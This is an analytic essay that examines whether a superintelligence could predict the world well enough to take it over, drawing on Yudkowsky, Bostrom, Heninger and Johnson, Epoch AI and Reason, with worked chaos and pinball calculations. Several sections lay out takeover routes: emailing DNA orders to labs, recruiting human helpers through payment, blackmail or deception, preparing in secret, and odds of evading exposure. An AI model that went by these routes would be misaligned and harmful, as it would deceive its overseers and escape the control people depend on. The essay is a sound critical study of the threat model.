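# Could a superintelligence predict the physical world well enough to take it over?

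## What the assumption is and where it sits in the argument

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks but still has to obey the laws of physics. Nobody has built one, but several companies have said they intend to, including Safe Superintelligence Inc., OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. Some researchers think that building a superintelligence would probably lead to an AI takeover, and that everyone would then die.

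Many versions of the fear that a superintelligence could take over the physical world assume that it could foresee and steer events so well that its actions would look like magic to us, without breaking physical law. The online essay *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* gives the example of Trevor Rainbolt, who looked at a photograph of nothing but blue sky and correctly placed it in Indonesia. If one person can do that, the reasoning goes, a far better mind could do things that would baffle everybody. The example is fair, but Rainbolt recognized a place from a clue already in the picture, and a forecaster may have no such clue.

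Both camps agree that any intelligent system has limits. Conn (2015), in *The Superintelligence Control Problem*, reports the researcher Daniel Dewey's view that physics and computational complexity set those limits, and that human brains and societies are probably far from them. Heninger and Johnson (2023), who doubt the assumption, imagine in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power, constrained only by the laws of physics. They do so because any problem it couldn't solve would also be beyond a less capable system. The two camps disagree about where the limits are and whether they would matter in a takeover.

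### The takeover argument in five steps

In its simplest form the argument runs as follows.

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Its goals conflict with ours.
3. It can predict the world well enough to find means that we can neither foresee nor counter.
4. With those means it takes control.
5. Humans die.

The subject here is the third step and what the last two steps draw from it. The second step, whether an AI would want to do any of this, has a large literature of its own and no settled answer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) finds reasonable arguments that misaligned goals and takeover are the default outcome if nobody works to prevent it. The philosopher Adam Bales disagrees. His own guess, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, is that AI will not seek power insatiably. We can ask what a hostile superintelligence would be able to do without settling that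 disagreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants AI development halted, also separates the two questions. MIRI's *The Problem* argues first that a misaligned superintelligence would have a motive to wipe us out, and then that it would have the ability.

Published versions of the argument often have no separate third step. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critical study, sets out a chain in which some misaligned systems seek power over people, the problem scales up until humanity has lost all its power, and that loss amounts to a catastrophe. The argument depends most on the scaling step, which needs a reason to expect that an AI seeking power would succeed. An AI that understood the world no better than its opponents did would be one more contender for world power, and many such contenders have failed.

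Better prediction is one way an AI could gain the power to take over, but there are others. Bales describes a future in which AI systems outnumber people, outperform them in many domains, and have already been put into armies and economies by people. Those systems might seize further power without exceptional foresight, at least if they could coordinate. So a takeover could still happen even if the third step is false, but the claim that a superintelligence starting with very little could take over by thinking would fail.

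There is a gap between the fourth step and the fifth as well. Bales distinguishes three ways in which people might lose power to AI systems:

- domination, where the systems exert illegitimate power over people;
- incapacitation, where people can no longer get food and shelter or build worthwhile lives;
- disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

None of these is extinction. Bales notes that disenfranchisement makes extinction more likely, because many decisions now rest with people who care whether humanity continues, and that safeguard would be lost. But a higher risk of extinction is well short of certainty. Amadori and colleagues face the same difficulty when they call one of their three schools of thought the "extinction doctrine". They concede that the label is not strictly accurate, since some of the school's scenarios leave humans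 alive under permanent subjugation or amid the ruins of civilisation, but they keep it because extinction is the outcome that members of the school predict most often.

To support the fifth step, a proponent therefore needs to identify either a way an AI could kill everyone or a reason to think that an AI in control would cause our deaths as a side effect. These may require quite different amounts of foresight. Making the planet uninhabitable after resistance has ended is probably easier to plan than killing a resisting population of billions by surprise.

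### Laplace's intellect

The idea that a great enough mind could predict the future is much older than computers. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave its classic statement in 1814, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He imagined "an intelligence" that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse it all. For this intelligence, which later writers named Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain", and the past and future would be equally plain.

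Laplace's model was astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same object and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun around the start of April 1759. Laplace took the comet's return as a triumph for the method and expected the same regularity everywhere. He wrote that the path of a single molecule of air is as fixed as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance.

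Laplace opens a book about probability with this passage to explain why people need probability. The human mind, he writes, approaches this intellect but will always remain "infinitely removed" from it, so he was not forecasting that anyone would ever have such powers.

Laplace's intellect has the laws, the data and the capacity to calculate. A superintelligence would by definition have great capacity to calculate, and it might improve on our knowledge of the laws. But it can't deduce data such as the position of an air molecule by thinking harder. Those have to be measured, and every instrument has finite precision. Heninger and Johnson emphasize this limit because in some systems a tiny measurement error soon grows large enough to ruin the forecast.

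They also list Laplace's picture as only one of three reasons why people credit a superintelligence with nearly unbounded power. The other two are that it would be a suspicious coincidence if humans happened to be near the maximum possible intelligence, and that AI already beats us at some tasks. Both hold even if Laplace was wrong about what anyone could predict. But they support the view that a superintelligence would be much better than us at a great many things, which is a much weaker claim than that nothing would be uncertain to it.

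### The strong form and the weak form

People often use the same name for two different claims. The stronger claim is that enough intelligence makes almost any physical or social outcome predictable in detail. If that were true, a sufficiently intelligent observer could study a family of four and then write out their whole day a year from now, including the minute at which one of the children will drop a cup.

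The weak form of the assumption is that a superintelligence could predict enough, in places of its own choosing, to defeat humanity. Similarly, a burglar can rob a house knowing little about the family except that they are out on weekday mornings and that the kitchen window does not lock. If he is wrong about this house, he can try the one next door.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion page by Heninger and Johnson, retells a story that depends on the strong form. An AI confined to a box says something to its keeper that slightly changes his tone of voice with the next person he meets. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending in tiny factories that kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson call this sort of argument ridiculous, because an unpredictable process would break the chain somewhere. They add that they know the story only by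 word of mouth and that few people's worries depend on it. In defense of the weak form, *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that chaos does limit what a superintelligence could do, but would not stop it from outsmarting humanity and taking over.

So refuting the strong form does not refute the weak form. People more often overlook that examples of AI outplaying humans in some domain are evidence for the weak form at most, and do not support plans like the one in the story.

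The weak form requires headroom in skills that lead to power. Headroom is AI Impacts' term for the gap between human skill and the best skill possible, which it illustrates with three games. Almost anyone can force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence would gain nothing. The best chess programs have been ahead of the best humans since 1997. In pinball, nobody, however clever, can plan more than a few bounces ahead, so a machine could beat us only by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the least predictable parts of the table. The weak form is true if at least one workable route to power resembles chess, even if all the others resemble pinball.

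That makes the claim much more plausible but also harder to test. The burglar's plan can be checked because it includes a specific window and hour. Until someone specifies the means of takeover, nobody can work out how much prediction would be enough, or whether that much is attainable.

### Prediction, statistics, control and means

Part of the confusion comes from running together four things that a draughty house with a thermostat keeps apart.

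Predicting an outcome in detail would mean, for example, stating the temperature in a hall at 3.17 next Thursday afternoon. No one can do this precisely, because the temperature depends on gusts of wind and on whether someone has just left the door open. Predicting the statistics is far easier. A year of past readings will give the average January temperature, the usual spread around it and a decent estimate of the heating bill.

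Control is different again, because it can work with little prediction. The thermostat switches the boiler on when the room falls below 19 degrees Celsius and off when it rises above 21, without forecasting the wind. The designer relied on one modest prediction, that running the boiler warms the room. Repeated measurement lets the thermostat respond to whatever else changes the temperature.

Control also depends on having sufficient means. Suppose the house loses 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 0 degrees outside, keeping the house at 20 degrees takes 4,000 watts. If the boiler can deliver only 3,000, the house will settle at 15 degrees, and neither a better thermostat nor a perfect weather forecast will make it warmer.

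The gap between the first two can be put in numbers. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. It proposes scoring a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability that he gave to whatever then happened. If an event occurs with frequency *p* and the forecaster always states the probability *q*, his average score is

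*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*),

which is highest when *q* equals *p*. For tosses of a fair coin the best a forecaster can do from the statistics alone is ln ½, or about −0.69 a toss. Laplace's intellect would know how each toss was going to land and would score 0. Only information about the individual toss can close that distance, and no amount of reflection on the fairness of coins will supply it. Two of the best-known proponents of the takeover argument thus work with a notion of prediction under which an excellent predictor may still be uncertain about a great deal.

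Steering, their other half, is close to what control means here. A commenter in an online discussion of *superintelligence is not omniscience* used the pinball example to argue that intelligence consists more in steering events toward an intended result than in forecasting them. An expert player keeps the ball in the region where he can go on controlling it. *The Structure of Opacity*, a personal essay, makes a similar distinction. One simplified description of a system may let you predict its average behaviour and another may let you control it, but there may be none that lets you predict its exact future.

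Means get the least attention of the four. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a rough formula for an agent's impact on the world, *IKC* + *KC* + *C*, where *I* is intelligence, *K* is usable knowledge and *C* is the set of actions open to the agent. Luuk calls *C* "control", but it corresponds to "means" here. Each variable runs from 0 to 1. Because *C* appears in every part of the sum, an agent with no means has no impact, however intelligent or knowledgeable it is. With *I* at zero, *KC* + *C* remains, so an agent with great authority and little understanding can still do enormous damage. The formula is schematic. Luuk built it to satisfy a few plausible conditions, and nobody has measured its variables. But it separates out a question that discussions of intelligence tend to obscure, namely how a system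 that begins as software would gain the use of laboratories, factories or weapons. One possible answer is that it would persuade people to provide them, in which case much depends on how predictable people are.

The third step of the argument is about prediction, while the fourth requires control and the means to exercise it. Showing that a superintelligence couldn't predict the world in detail therefore cannot settle whether a takeover is possible. A superintelligence might also predict the world very well and still lack the means to take it over.

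This raises two questions. The first is how much of the world any intelligence can predict, in detail or on average, and how much it can steer without predicting. The second is whether the people who expect extinction say how it would happen. MIRI holds that predicting the specifics of what a superintelligence would do seems impossible today, and that this is no reason for optimism. Amadori and colleagues find the same combination across the extinction doctrine as a whole, whose proponents don't claim to forecast events precisely but still expect an outcome incompatible with human life. Critics may see a missing step in this argument, but proponents think missing details are what one should expect when facing a much stronger opponent.

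## How takeover arguments use the assumption

The best-known written versions of the takeover argument differ considerably in how much foresight they attribute to a superintelligence. Some describe a route to power step by step, so a reader can work out what the AI would have to predict, while others describe only the outcome. With one partial exception, none depends on the strong form of the assumption.

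### The mail-order route

Three of these texts describe the same route, which comes from Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. An AI learns to predict the folding well enough to design proteins for particular jobs. It emails the matching DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes them to order, then gets someone online to mix the vials that arrive, through payment, blackmail or deception. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions and builds a better machine. After repeating this process, the AI has molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build products, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules precisely.

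Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take "on the order of a week" once the AI could solve the folding problem. An AI thinking a million times faster than a person could do some 19,000 years' worth of human thinking in that week. He offered the route only as one he had thought of himself, and assumed that a smarter planner would find a better one. He claimed more generally that the AI would combine whatever abilities it had: "If one path is blocked, you choose another." This is very nearly the weak form, because the AI doesn't have to know in advance which path will work, so long as one does.

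In his 2022 post *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky argues more bluntly that a powerful enough mind with a moderately wide channel to the outside world "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) He again gives the mail-order route as a lower bound on what such a mind could do. He also teases earlier critics who used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding without a planet-sized computer. People have asked this less often since DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 began predicting protein shapes accurately in 2020.

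He is right about those critics, and their mistake should make us slower to call a prediction impossible because it looks hard. But AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over the previous half-century. Designing proteins that assemble themselves into a programmable machine is a further problem, and nobody had a collection of solved examples for it.

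The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts the steps by difficulty in *Cognitive Superpowers*, the sixth chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Only two of them, designing the proteins and getting from crude to advanced machinery, need abilities beyond ours. The others are within human ability, since people already find gullible strangers online and a human thought of the plan. Bostrom thinks an accomplice with "a single pair of helping human hands" would probably be enough for the AI to complete the secret part of its preparations.

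So the mail-order route requires the AI to predict a lot about molecules but little about anything else. Even with molecules, it can learn from failure, since it can order another batch when a vial does nothing. Bostrom expects some failures that the AI does not foresee, and lists dealing with "unanticipated bugs and malfunctions" among the skills an engineering AI might need.

Repeated attempts are risky because the plan has to stay secret until nobody can stop it. Suppose that each stranger the AI approaches has a 5 percent chance of agreeing to help and a 1 percent chance of reporting the approach. If the AI keeps approaching strangers until one of them does either, the chance that it is reported before it gets a helper is about one in six. If it could pick strangers with a 50 percent chance of agreeing and the same 1 percent chance of reporting, that would fall to about one in fifty.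 These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how better prediction would lower the risk of exposure. The AI would only need a rough idea of who is likely to agree, not certainty about what any particular person will do.

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky recognises this limit in a different case. He writes that an AI that set out to destroy every advanced AI chip in the world would not get a thousand failed attempts, because people would notice. He also expects a hostile AI to wait until it is confident of winning. It would then have to predict its own chances against an opponent it has never fought, which the mail-order steps leave out. An overconfident AI might strike too early and alert humanity.

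### Claims about the destination

Bostrom calls the concrete details of any takeover scenario unknowable, and says that a scenario can at best show a minimum for how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could achieve its goals. His main claim is that a superintelligence with no rivals, and no safeguards that people had set up beforehand, would "likely produce an outcome that would involve reconfiguring terrestrial resources" to suit those goals.

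Bostrom divides the takeover into four phases: researchers build an AI that can improve itself, it improves itself until it far surpasses them, it prepares in secret, and finally it acts in the open. In the secret phase it "develops a robust plan for achieving its long-term goals". A robust plan, in the ordinary sense, still works when some of the planner's expectations turn out wrong, so a planner who could foresee everything would not need one. By the last phase, as Bostrom describes it, the AI is strong enough to do without secrecy, so it could make mistakes in full view and carry on.

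This argument relies heavily on six abilities that Bostrom calls superpowers: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Anyone who can out-plan all other planners put together is clearly well placed to win, but the claim that greater intelligence would bring abilities on that scale needs an argument.

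The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading group's notes, doubts that it would. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over nature. Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not run their lives, and he suggests that a superintelligence might stand in the same relation to us. Another possibility in the notes is that humans became powerful because they got better at storing and passing on knowledge. This helps the skeptic less than it seems to, because computers are extremely good at storing and copying information. Davis's point is harder to answer. It counts against the weak form as well as the strong one, and it doesn't rely on chaos or any other limit on prediction.

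In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares also put more weight on the outcome they predict than on the steps leading to it. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they grant that the exact technology a superintelligence would develop is "difficult to call", but they think it is "an easier call" that the technology would work close to the limits of physics. Both are forecasts by people about an AI, and neither implies that the AI could forecast everything else.

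*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the supplement, supports the easier call by arguing from living things. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and they can copy themselves in less than a day. Every cell contains ribosomes, which assemble proteins according to whatever instructions they receive. So tiny self-copying factories are possible, because they already exist. The page then argues that evolution is a poor designer which a good engineer could beat. Evolution can make only small changes, each of which has to be useful at once or at least survive. That is why the nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs all the way down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and comes back up, about fifteen feet in all. Rerouting it would take several changes that don't help separately, but an engineer can make them all at once.

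This is a good argument that better machines than algae could exist, but a much weaker guide to how long it would take to design one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that physical possibility doesn't prove that engineers will succeed, and that an AI would have to spend time on physical tests. They expect the delay to be slight. That expectation implicitly assumes the weak form of the assumption, because the AI would need a great many tests unless it could predict how most of its designs would behave.

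The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two after taking over the work of invention. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, quotes this prediction and divides the reasoning behind it into two claims. The first is that AI systems would improve very quickly once they did all AI research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that enough of these systems could then build such technologies within a couple of years, which hardly anyone has studied. Epoch AI notes that a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, yet people rarely try to work out how hard nanotechnology would be.

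Cotra's claim doesn't depend on either form of the assumption. A huge number of capable researchers could develop nanotechnology by trial and error, provided the trials were quick enough. The claim does depend on how much work is involved, which Epoch AI proposes a way to estimate. The method is to define a specific technology precisely, state assumptions about the number, speed and equipment of the AI workers, and estimate how long they would take to build it. The workers needn't be superintelligent, because if a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. A negative answer would be less conclusive, since cleverer AIs might still succeed, but it would show which abilities the disagreement depends on.

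Epoch AI knows of only one public analysis of this kind. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. Similar methods have succeeded before, though Epoch AI admits it picked its examples because they worked. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel, but not gunpowder, could get a rocket to the speeds needed for space travel.

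| Text | What the superintelligence could do | Form needed |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter | Go from protein design to nanotechnology in about a week, switching paths if one fails | Weak |
| Yudkowsky's 2022 post | Gain overwhelming power through any moderately wide channel to the world | Weak, with one remark about people that comes near the strong form |
| Bostrom's 2014 chapter | Prepare a robust plan in secret, then reshape the Earth's resources | Weak while it needs secrecy, neither afterwards |
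| Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, with its supplement | Develop technology close to the limits of physics after modest testing | Weak |
| Cotra, as Epoch AI quotes her | Invent nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two | Neither |

Even the weak form is a large claim in most of these rows. An AI that could design working molecular machinery with few failures would be far ahead of every laboratory. But it would be ahead in only one field, which it would have chosen because prediction was feasible there.

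### The tone-of-voice story

None of these texts contains a plan like the tone-of-voice story, which Heninger and Johnson knew only by word of mouth. In that story, the AI acts once and can't intervene again. Suppose 30 things must happen between the changed tone of voice and the first factory, and each has a 90 percent chance of going as planned, independent of the others. The whole chain would then work about 4 percent of the time, and 90 percent is a generous estimate of the chance that a stranger will respond as planned to a slightly irritable remark. On the mail-order route, the AI gets a reply to each email and can change its plan.

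The closest written example is a remark in Yudkowsky's 2022 post. He suggests that an AI much smarter than us would probably need only to produce output that people look at in order to "navigate its way out of the causal systems that are humans". This treats a person as a mechanism that a clever enough operator can control from outside, and it would require something like the strong form if the AI had to work out every reaction in advance. But an AI in conversation sees people's replies, so it has to predict them only well enough to choose its next message. That is much easier than predicting how they will affect other people later. Yudkowsky has also written that a superintelligence could derive physics from a few frames of video, but that claim is about finding laws, and knowing the laws of physics would not be enough to predict whom the keeper meets next.

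The tone-of-voice story is an argument against a view that hardly anyone seems to have defended in print. Most of Heninger and Johnson's AI Impacts page is about other arguments. For example, they question whether an AI could simulate a particular person, try thousands of messages on the simulation and send the one that worked. That is a serious proposal, and it depends on how well anyone can predict a brain. They also observe that designers of any kind tend to prefer less chaotic systems because they make planning easier. This would help explain why the written scenarios rely on laboratories and factories, where people have already worked hard to make the same action give the same result.

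Other critics attack the strong form of the assumption without the story. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a magazine review of the 2025 book, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of assuming that intelligence and speed "translate directly into omnipotent control". Their argument doesn't need an assumption that strong. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that almost nobody can predict most share prices better than the market does, but also mention that Warren Buffett made twelve billion dollars in six years from Bank of America. Buffett didn't need to predict the whole market to do this, because he was right about one bank at a time he chose and had the money to act on it.

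### What defenders mean by "magic"

The defenders cause some of the confusion themselves by writing about magic. The 2008 chapter explains that a superintelligence would seem magical to us in the way a human with a gun seems magical to a wolf, which can't understand how the gun works or what went into making it. The magic is ordinary technology that relies on regularities the observer doesn't know.

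The 2022 post gives the example of people in the thirteenth century who see the correct design of an air conditioner but still don't understand why cold air comes out. The machine compresses a gas, which makes it hot, and sheds the heat outdoors until the gas turns to liquid. It then lets the liquid expand and evaporate, which makes it cold. A medieval craftsman could study every pipe in the drawing without working this out, because he wouldn't know how pressure, evaporation and temperature are related.

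An air conditioner takes hardly any forecasting. It works in Cairo and Houston, and its designer didn't need to know next week's weather in either city. So a superintelligence could be magical in this sense without being able to predict much, if it knew a few useful regularities that we did not. The essay on people's low threshold for magic uses "magic" more loosely. Rainbolt's trick with the blue sky amazes us because he is much better at it than we expected anyone to be, though anybody can understand in principle how it is done.

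The argument also requires that useful unknown regularities exist and that someone finds them. Yudkowsky thinks the human brain is a promising place to look, and he cites optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis as signs of how badly we understand it. He allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at something as simple as tic-tac-toe, but he argues that in a very complicated domain that we understand poorly, we should expect to lose to moves we couldn't follow even if we saw them.

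Heninger and Johnson draw almost the opposite lesson from complexity. They report on their AI Impacts page that small errors in predicting some neurons grow substantially in less than a second, so some things a brain will do are impossible to foresee. The two positions are compatible, because a person can draw an optical illusion that fools nearly everyone without knowing the state of any viewer's neurons. But an illusion about the length of two lines doesn't persuade anyone to hand over a laboratory. Yudkowsky's examples show that brains have exploitable quirks, not whether any of them would be much use in a takeover.

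The other difficulty is discovering regularities. People got from the thirteenth century to the air conditioner by doing experiments on gases for generations, not by reflection. An AI looking for new regularities would probably have to do experiments too.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter also uses magic as an assumption for people designing a safe AI. This assumption is easy to mistake for a prediction. "Absolute power is a conservative engineering assumption," he writes, and he argues that a design that would hurt us if the AI had magic is wrong whether or not the AI ever gets any. Engineers similarly design a bridge to carry far more than the heaviest lorry they expect. Yudkowsky's advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that an AI would have such power. Somebody who argues that a superintelligence *would* kill everyone has to show that it would actually have the power to do so.

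### Intelligence as predicting and steering

The 2025 book defines intelligence as "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world". The supplement compares this to defining an engine by what it does. A rocket engine and a hamster in its wheel have little in common inside, but both turn some other kind of energy into motion. Similarly, the stock market predicts and the chess program Stockfish steers, each in a narrow domain, though neither is much like a brain.

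Yudkowsky and Soares separate prediction from steering because the two behave differently as a mind improves. Good predictors with the same information come to agree, since there is only one world to check their predictions against. Good steerers needn't agree. Two skilled generals, for example, can fight on opposite sides of a war. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or acts as though it had a probability for each possibility and a number, its utility, for how much it wants each outcome. Experience can show that the probabilities were badly off, but not that the utilities were.

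Reason objects that if intelligence includes steering the world by definition, every sufficiently intelligent system counts as a world-shaping agent without anyone having to show that real AI systems would turn out that way. It argues that understanding the world and acting on it are separate capacities. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict how long a journey will take but can't drive the car or clear the road. Steering also takes feedback, memory, lasting goals and some way to act.

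The supplement responds to this complaint by arguing that although prediction and steering are mathematically separate, an AI need not have a separate part for each, and very good prediction requires steering. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering, and predicting the physical world may also require you to develop a theory, design an experiment and build the apparatus. If you find halfway through that you need stronger magnets, you have to get them.

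Reason argues that this reply shows only that a system unable to act can't make certain predictions. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate than one that couldn't, but it still wouldn't control the weather.

Reason is half right that the takeover argument is circular. If we replace the word "superintelligence" with "a system that predicts and steers far better than any human", the argument still works as before, and its conclusion is no more true by definition than it was. But the first step, that somebody builds the system, is now a stronger claim, because a superb forecaster that only answered questions would no longer be enough. The authors don't insist on their definition ("Words are just words", they write), so they should be content to defend that step openly.

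They would have a fair case, because Reason's account of AI agents is out of date. It describes language models as prediction without steering, and says the parts of an agent that set goals and make plans rely on traditional techniques that people can interpret. Developers now train the models themselves to plan and act through long tasks.

The reply about experiments is weaker than it needs to be. A forecasting system that launches its own weather balloons steers the balloons, but Reason is correct that this doesn't change the weather. How much of the world a predictor has to steer depends on what it is trying to predict. To answer a question about magnets, it might need a lab bench and some money. To find out whether a new drug works in people, it would need volunteers, doctors, money and permission, and a system in charge of all those would already have some of the means that a takeover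 requires. The reply is therefore most convincing when the experiments are large, but large experiments are also the hardest to hide, and they give other people a chance to refuse.

Reason takes this concession further, arguing that if a superintelligence must deal with the outside world to learn about it, it will meet markets, societies and ecosystems that react to whatever it does. Some of these, Reason adds, are computationally irreducible, which means that nobody can find out what they will do faster than by letting them run. This would be a serious obstacle to an AI that tried to steer a whole civilisation in detail. It would probably be less of an obstacle to an AI on the mail-order route, which would be trying to control only the contents of a few vials and the actions of whoever had agreed to mix them.

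## What chaos puts out of reach of any predictor

Some systems far simpler than a market or an ecosystem are hard to predict even when the observer doesn't interfere with them. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so two balls launched almost identically soon follow quite different paths.

Suppose an observer knows the starting state to within a small error *d*. After a time *t* the error is roughly

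*d* · exp(*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the system's Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Eventually the error reaches the largest size that the observer can tolerate. If we set the expression equal to that tolerance and solve for *t*, we get

horizon = *T* · ln(tolerance/*d*).

The forecast horizon is the time it takes for a forecast's error to grow as large as the system's ordinary range of variation. After that, a detailed forecast is no better than long-run averages.

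Better measurement makes *d* smaller, but because of the logarithm it extends the horizon very little. Each tenfold improvement in precision adds only 2.3 Lyapunov times. If the Lyapunov time is a day, measuring a million times more precisely adds about two weeks. Heninger and Johnson point out that errors also have other sources. A predictor may apply a theory outside the range where it has been tested, round off numbers in its calculations, or overlook some outside influence. A superintelligence could reduce all of these errors, but it would still face the random jostling of atoms and, below that, quantum effects.

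### Pinball

Heninger analyzes an idealized game of pinball for AI Impacts. Three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with gaps *L* of 5 cm between them. The ball moves at constant speed, and the player tries to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible by choosing how to launch it.

Imagine two launches on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Both balls hit the same disk, but because the disk is curved, they meet its surface at slightly different angles. For a head-on hit, the angles differ by *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of 2*d*/*R* to each other and are 2*dL*/*R* apart after crossing the gap. With these disks, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least about five, since glancing hits spread the paths more than head-on ones.

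If the launch is off by 10⁻¹⁰ m, roughly the width of an atom, 12 bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. A ball predicted to hit the centre of a disk could then miss it. The general formula gives a similar horizon of 11.9 bounces, which is the Lyapunov time (1/ln 5, or 0.62 of a bounce) multiplied by ln(2 cm/10⁻¹⁰ m).

AI Impacts concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces of a pinball, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to fix the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. The principle doesn't impose that limit on something as heavy as a pinball. It requires an object with a very definite position to have an indefinite momentum, but momentum is mass times velocity, so the heavier the object, the less uncertain its velocity has to be.

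AI Impacts gives no figure for a real ball, so the following sum is original here. Take a ball of 80 g moving at 1 metre per second, which crosses a gap in 0.05 seconds. If its position is uncertain by Δ*x*, its velocity is uncertain by at least ħ/(2*m*Δ*x*), where *m* is its mass and ħ is 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Over a time *t* that adds ħ*t*/(2*m*Δ*x*) to the uncertainty in position. A smaller Δ*x* makes this addition larger, and the best compromise is

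Δ*x* = √(ħ*t*/2*m*) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ m.

The two uncertainties together come to roughly 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times smaller than an atom. But uncertainty grows about fivefold with each bounce, and 5¹⁰ is about ten million, so the extra precision adds only ten bounces, raising the ceiling from 12 to about 22. AI Impacts' conclusion therefore largely holds, even though its physics was off by a factor of ten million.

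Predicting even 22 bounces would take an enormous amount of data. By a similar calculation, the gravity of a 70 kg person standing two metres away shifts the ball by about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² m in the time it takes to cross one gap. A predictor that ignored this person could no longer predict the ball's path after about 14 bounces. A predictor working at the quantum limit would have to account for people half a kilometre away. It would have to observe where those people were standing, because it could not work that out through intelligence alone.

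Beyond the quantum limit, measuring the ball more precisely doesn't help. Heninger explains in an appendix that a quantum description of the ball spreads out at the same rate as the error in a classical prediction, until it covers the whole board and gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place. These limits assume the player can't touch the ball after launching it, and a player who can keep nudging it is much better off.

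### From pinball to superintelligence

Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, draws a far bigger conclusion from the same arithmetic. Guinn's first example is a rule that produces each number in a sequence by squaring the one before and subtracting 1.9:

*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁² − 1.9.

Starting from 0.5, the sequence goes to −1.65, then to 0.8225, and keeps jumping between −2 and 2 without repeating. Guinn treats *x* as a position in metres and supposes the starting point is measured to within 10⁻¹⁰ m. After 49 steps, the forecast is off by more than 50 percent. Measuring a million times more precisely extends this to 74 steps, which fits the formula with a Lyapunov time of about 1.8 steps. Guinn then considers a measurement to within the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ m, which is the finest precision thought possible. This makes the horizon only 3.14 times as long as it was with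 the first measurement.

The other example is the three-body problem, in which three objects move under one another's gravity. Reducing the measurement error from 10⁻¹⁰ m to 10⁻³⁵ m extends the prediction horizon from 1,865 seconds to 10,394 seconds. Measuring ten trillion trillion times more precisely makes the horizon 5.6 times as long.

The squaring example doesn't support Guinn's inference that the abilities of superintelligent machines "may only be minimally, if at all, greater than current human capabilities". Anyone with a laptop can apply the squaring rule perfectly, so only the measurement can be improved. The example leaves out everything that intelligence might contribute, such as finding the rule in the first place. AlphaFold 2 succeeded with proteins because it had a better method, not more precise measurements.

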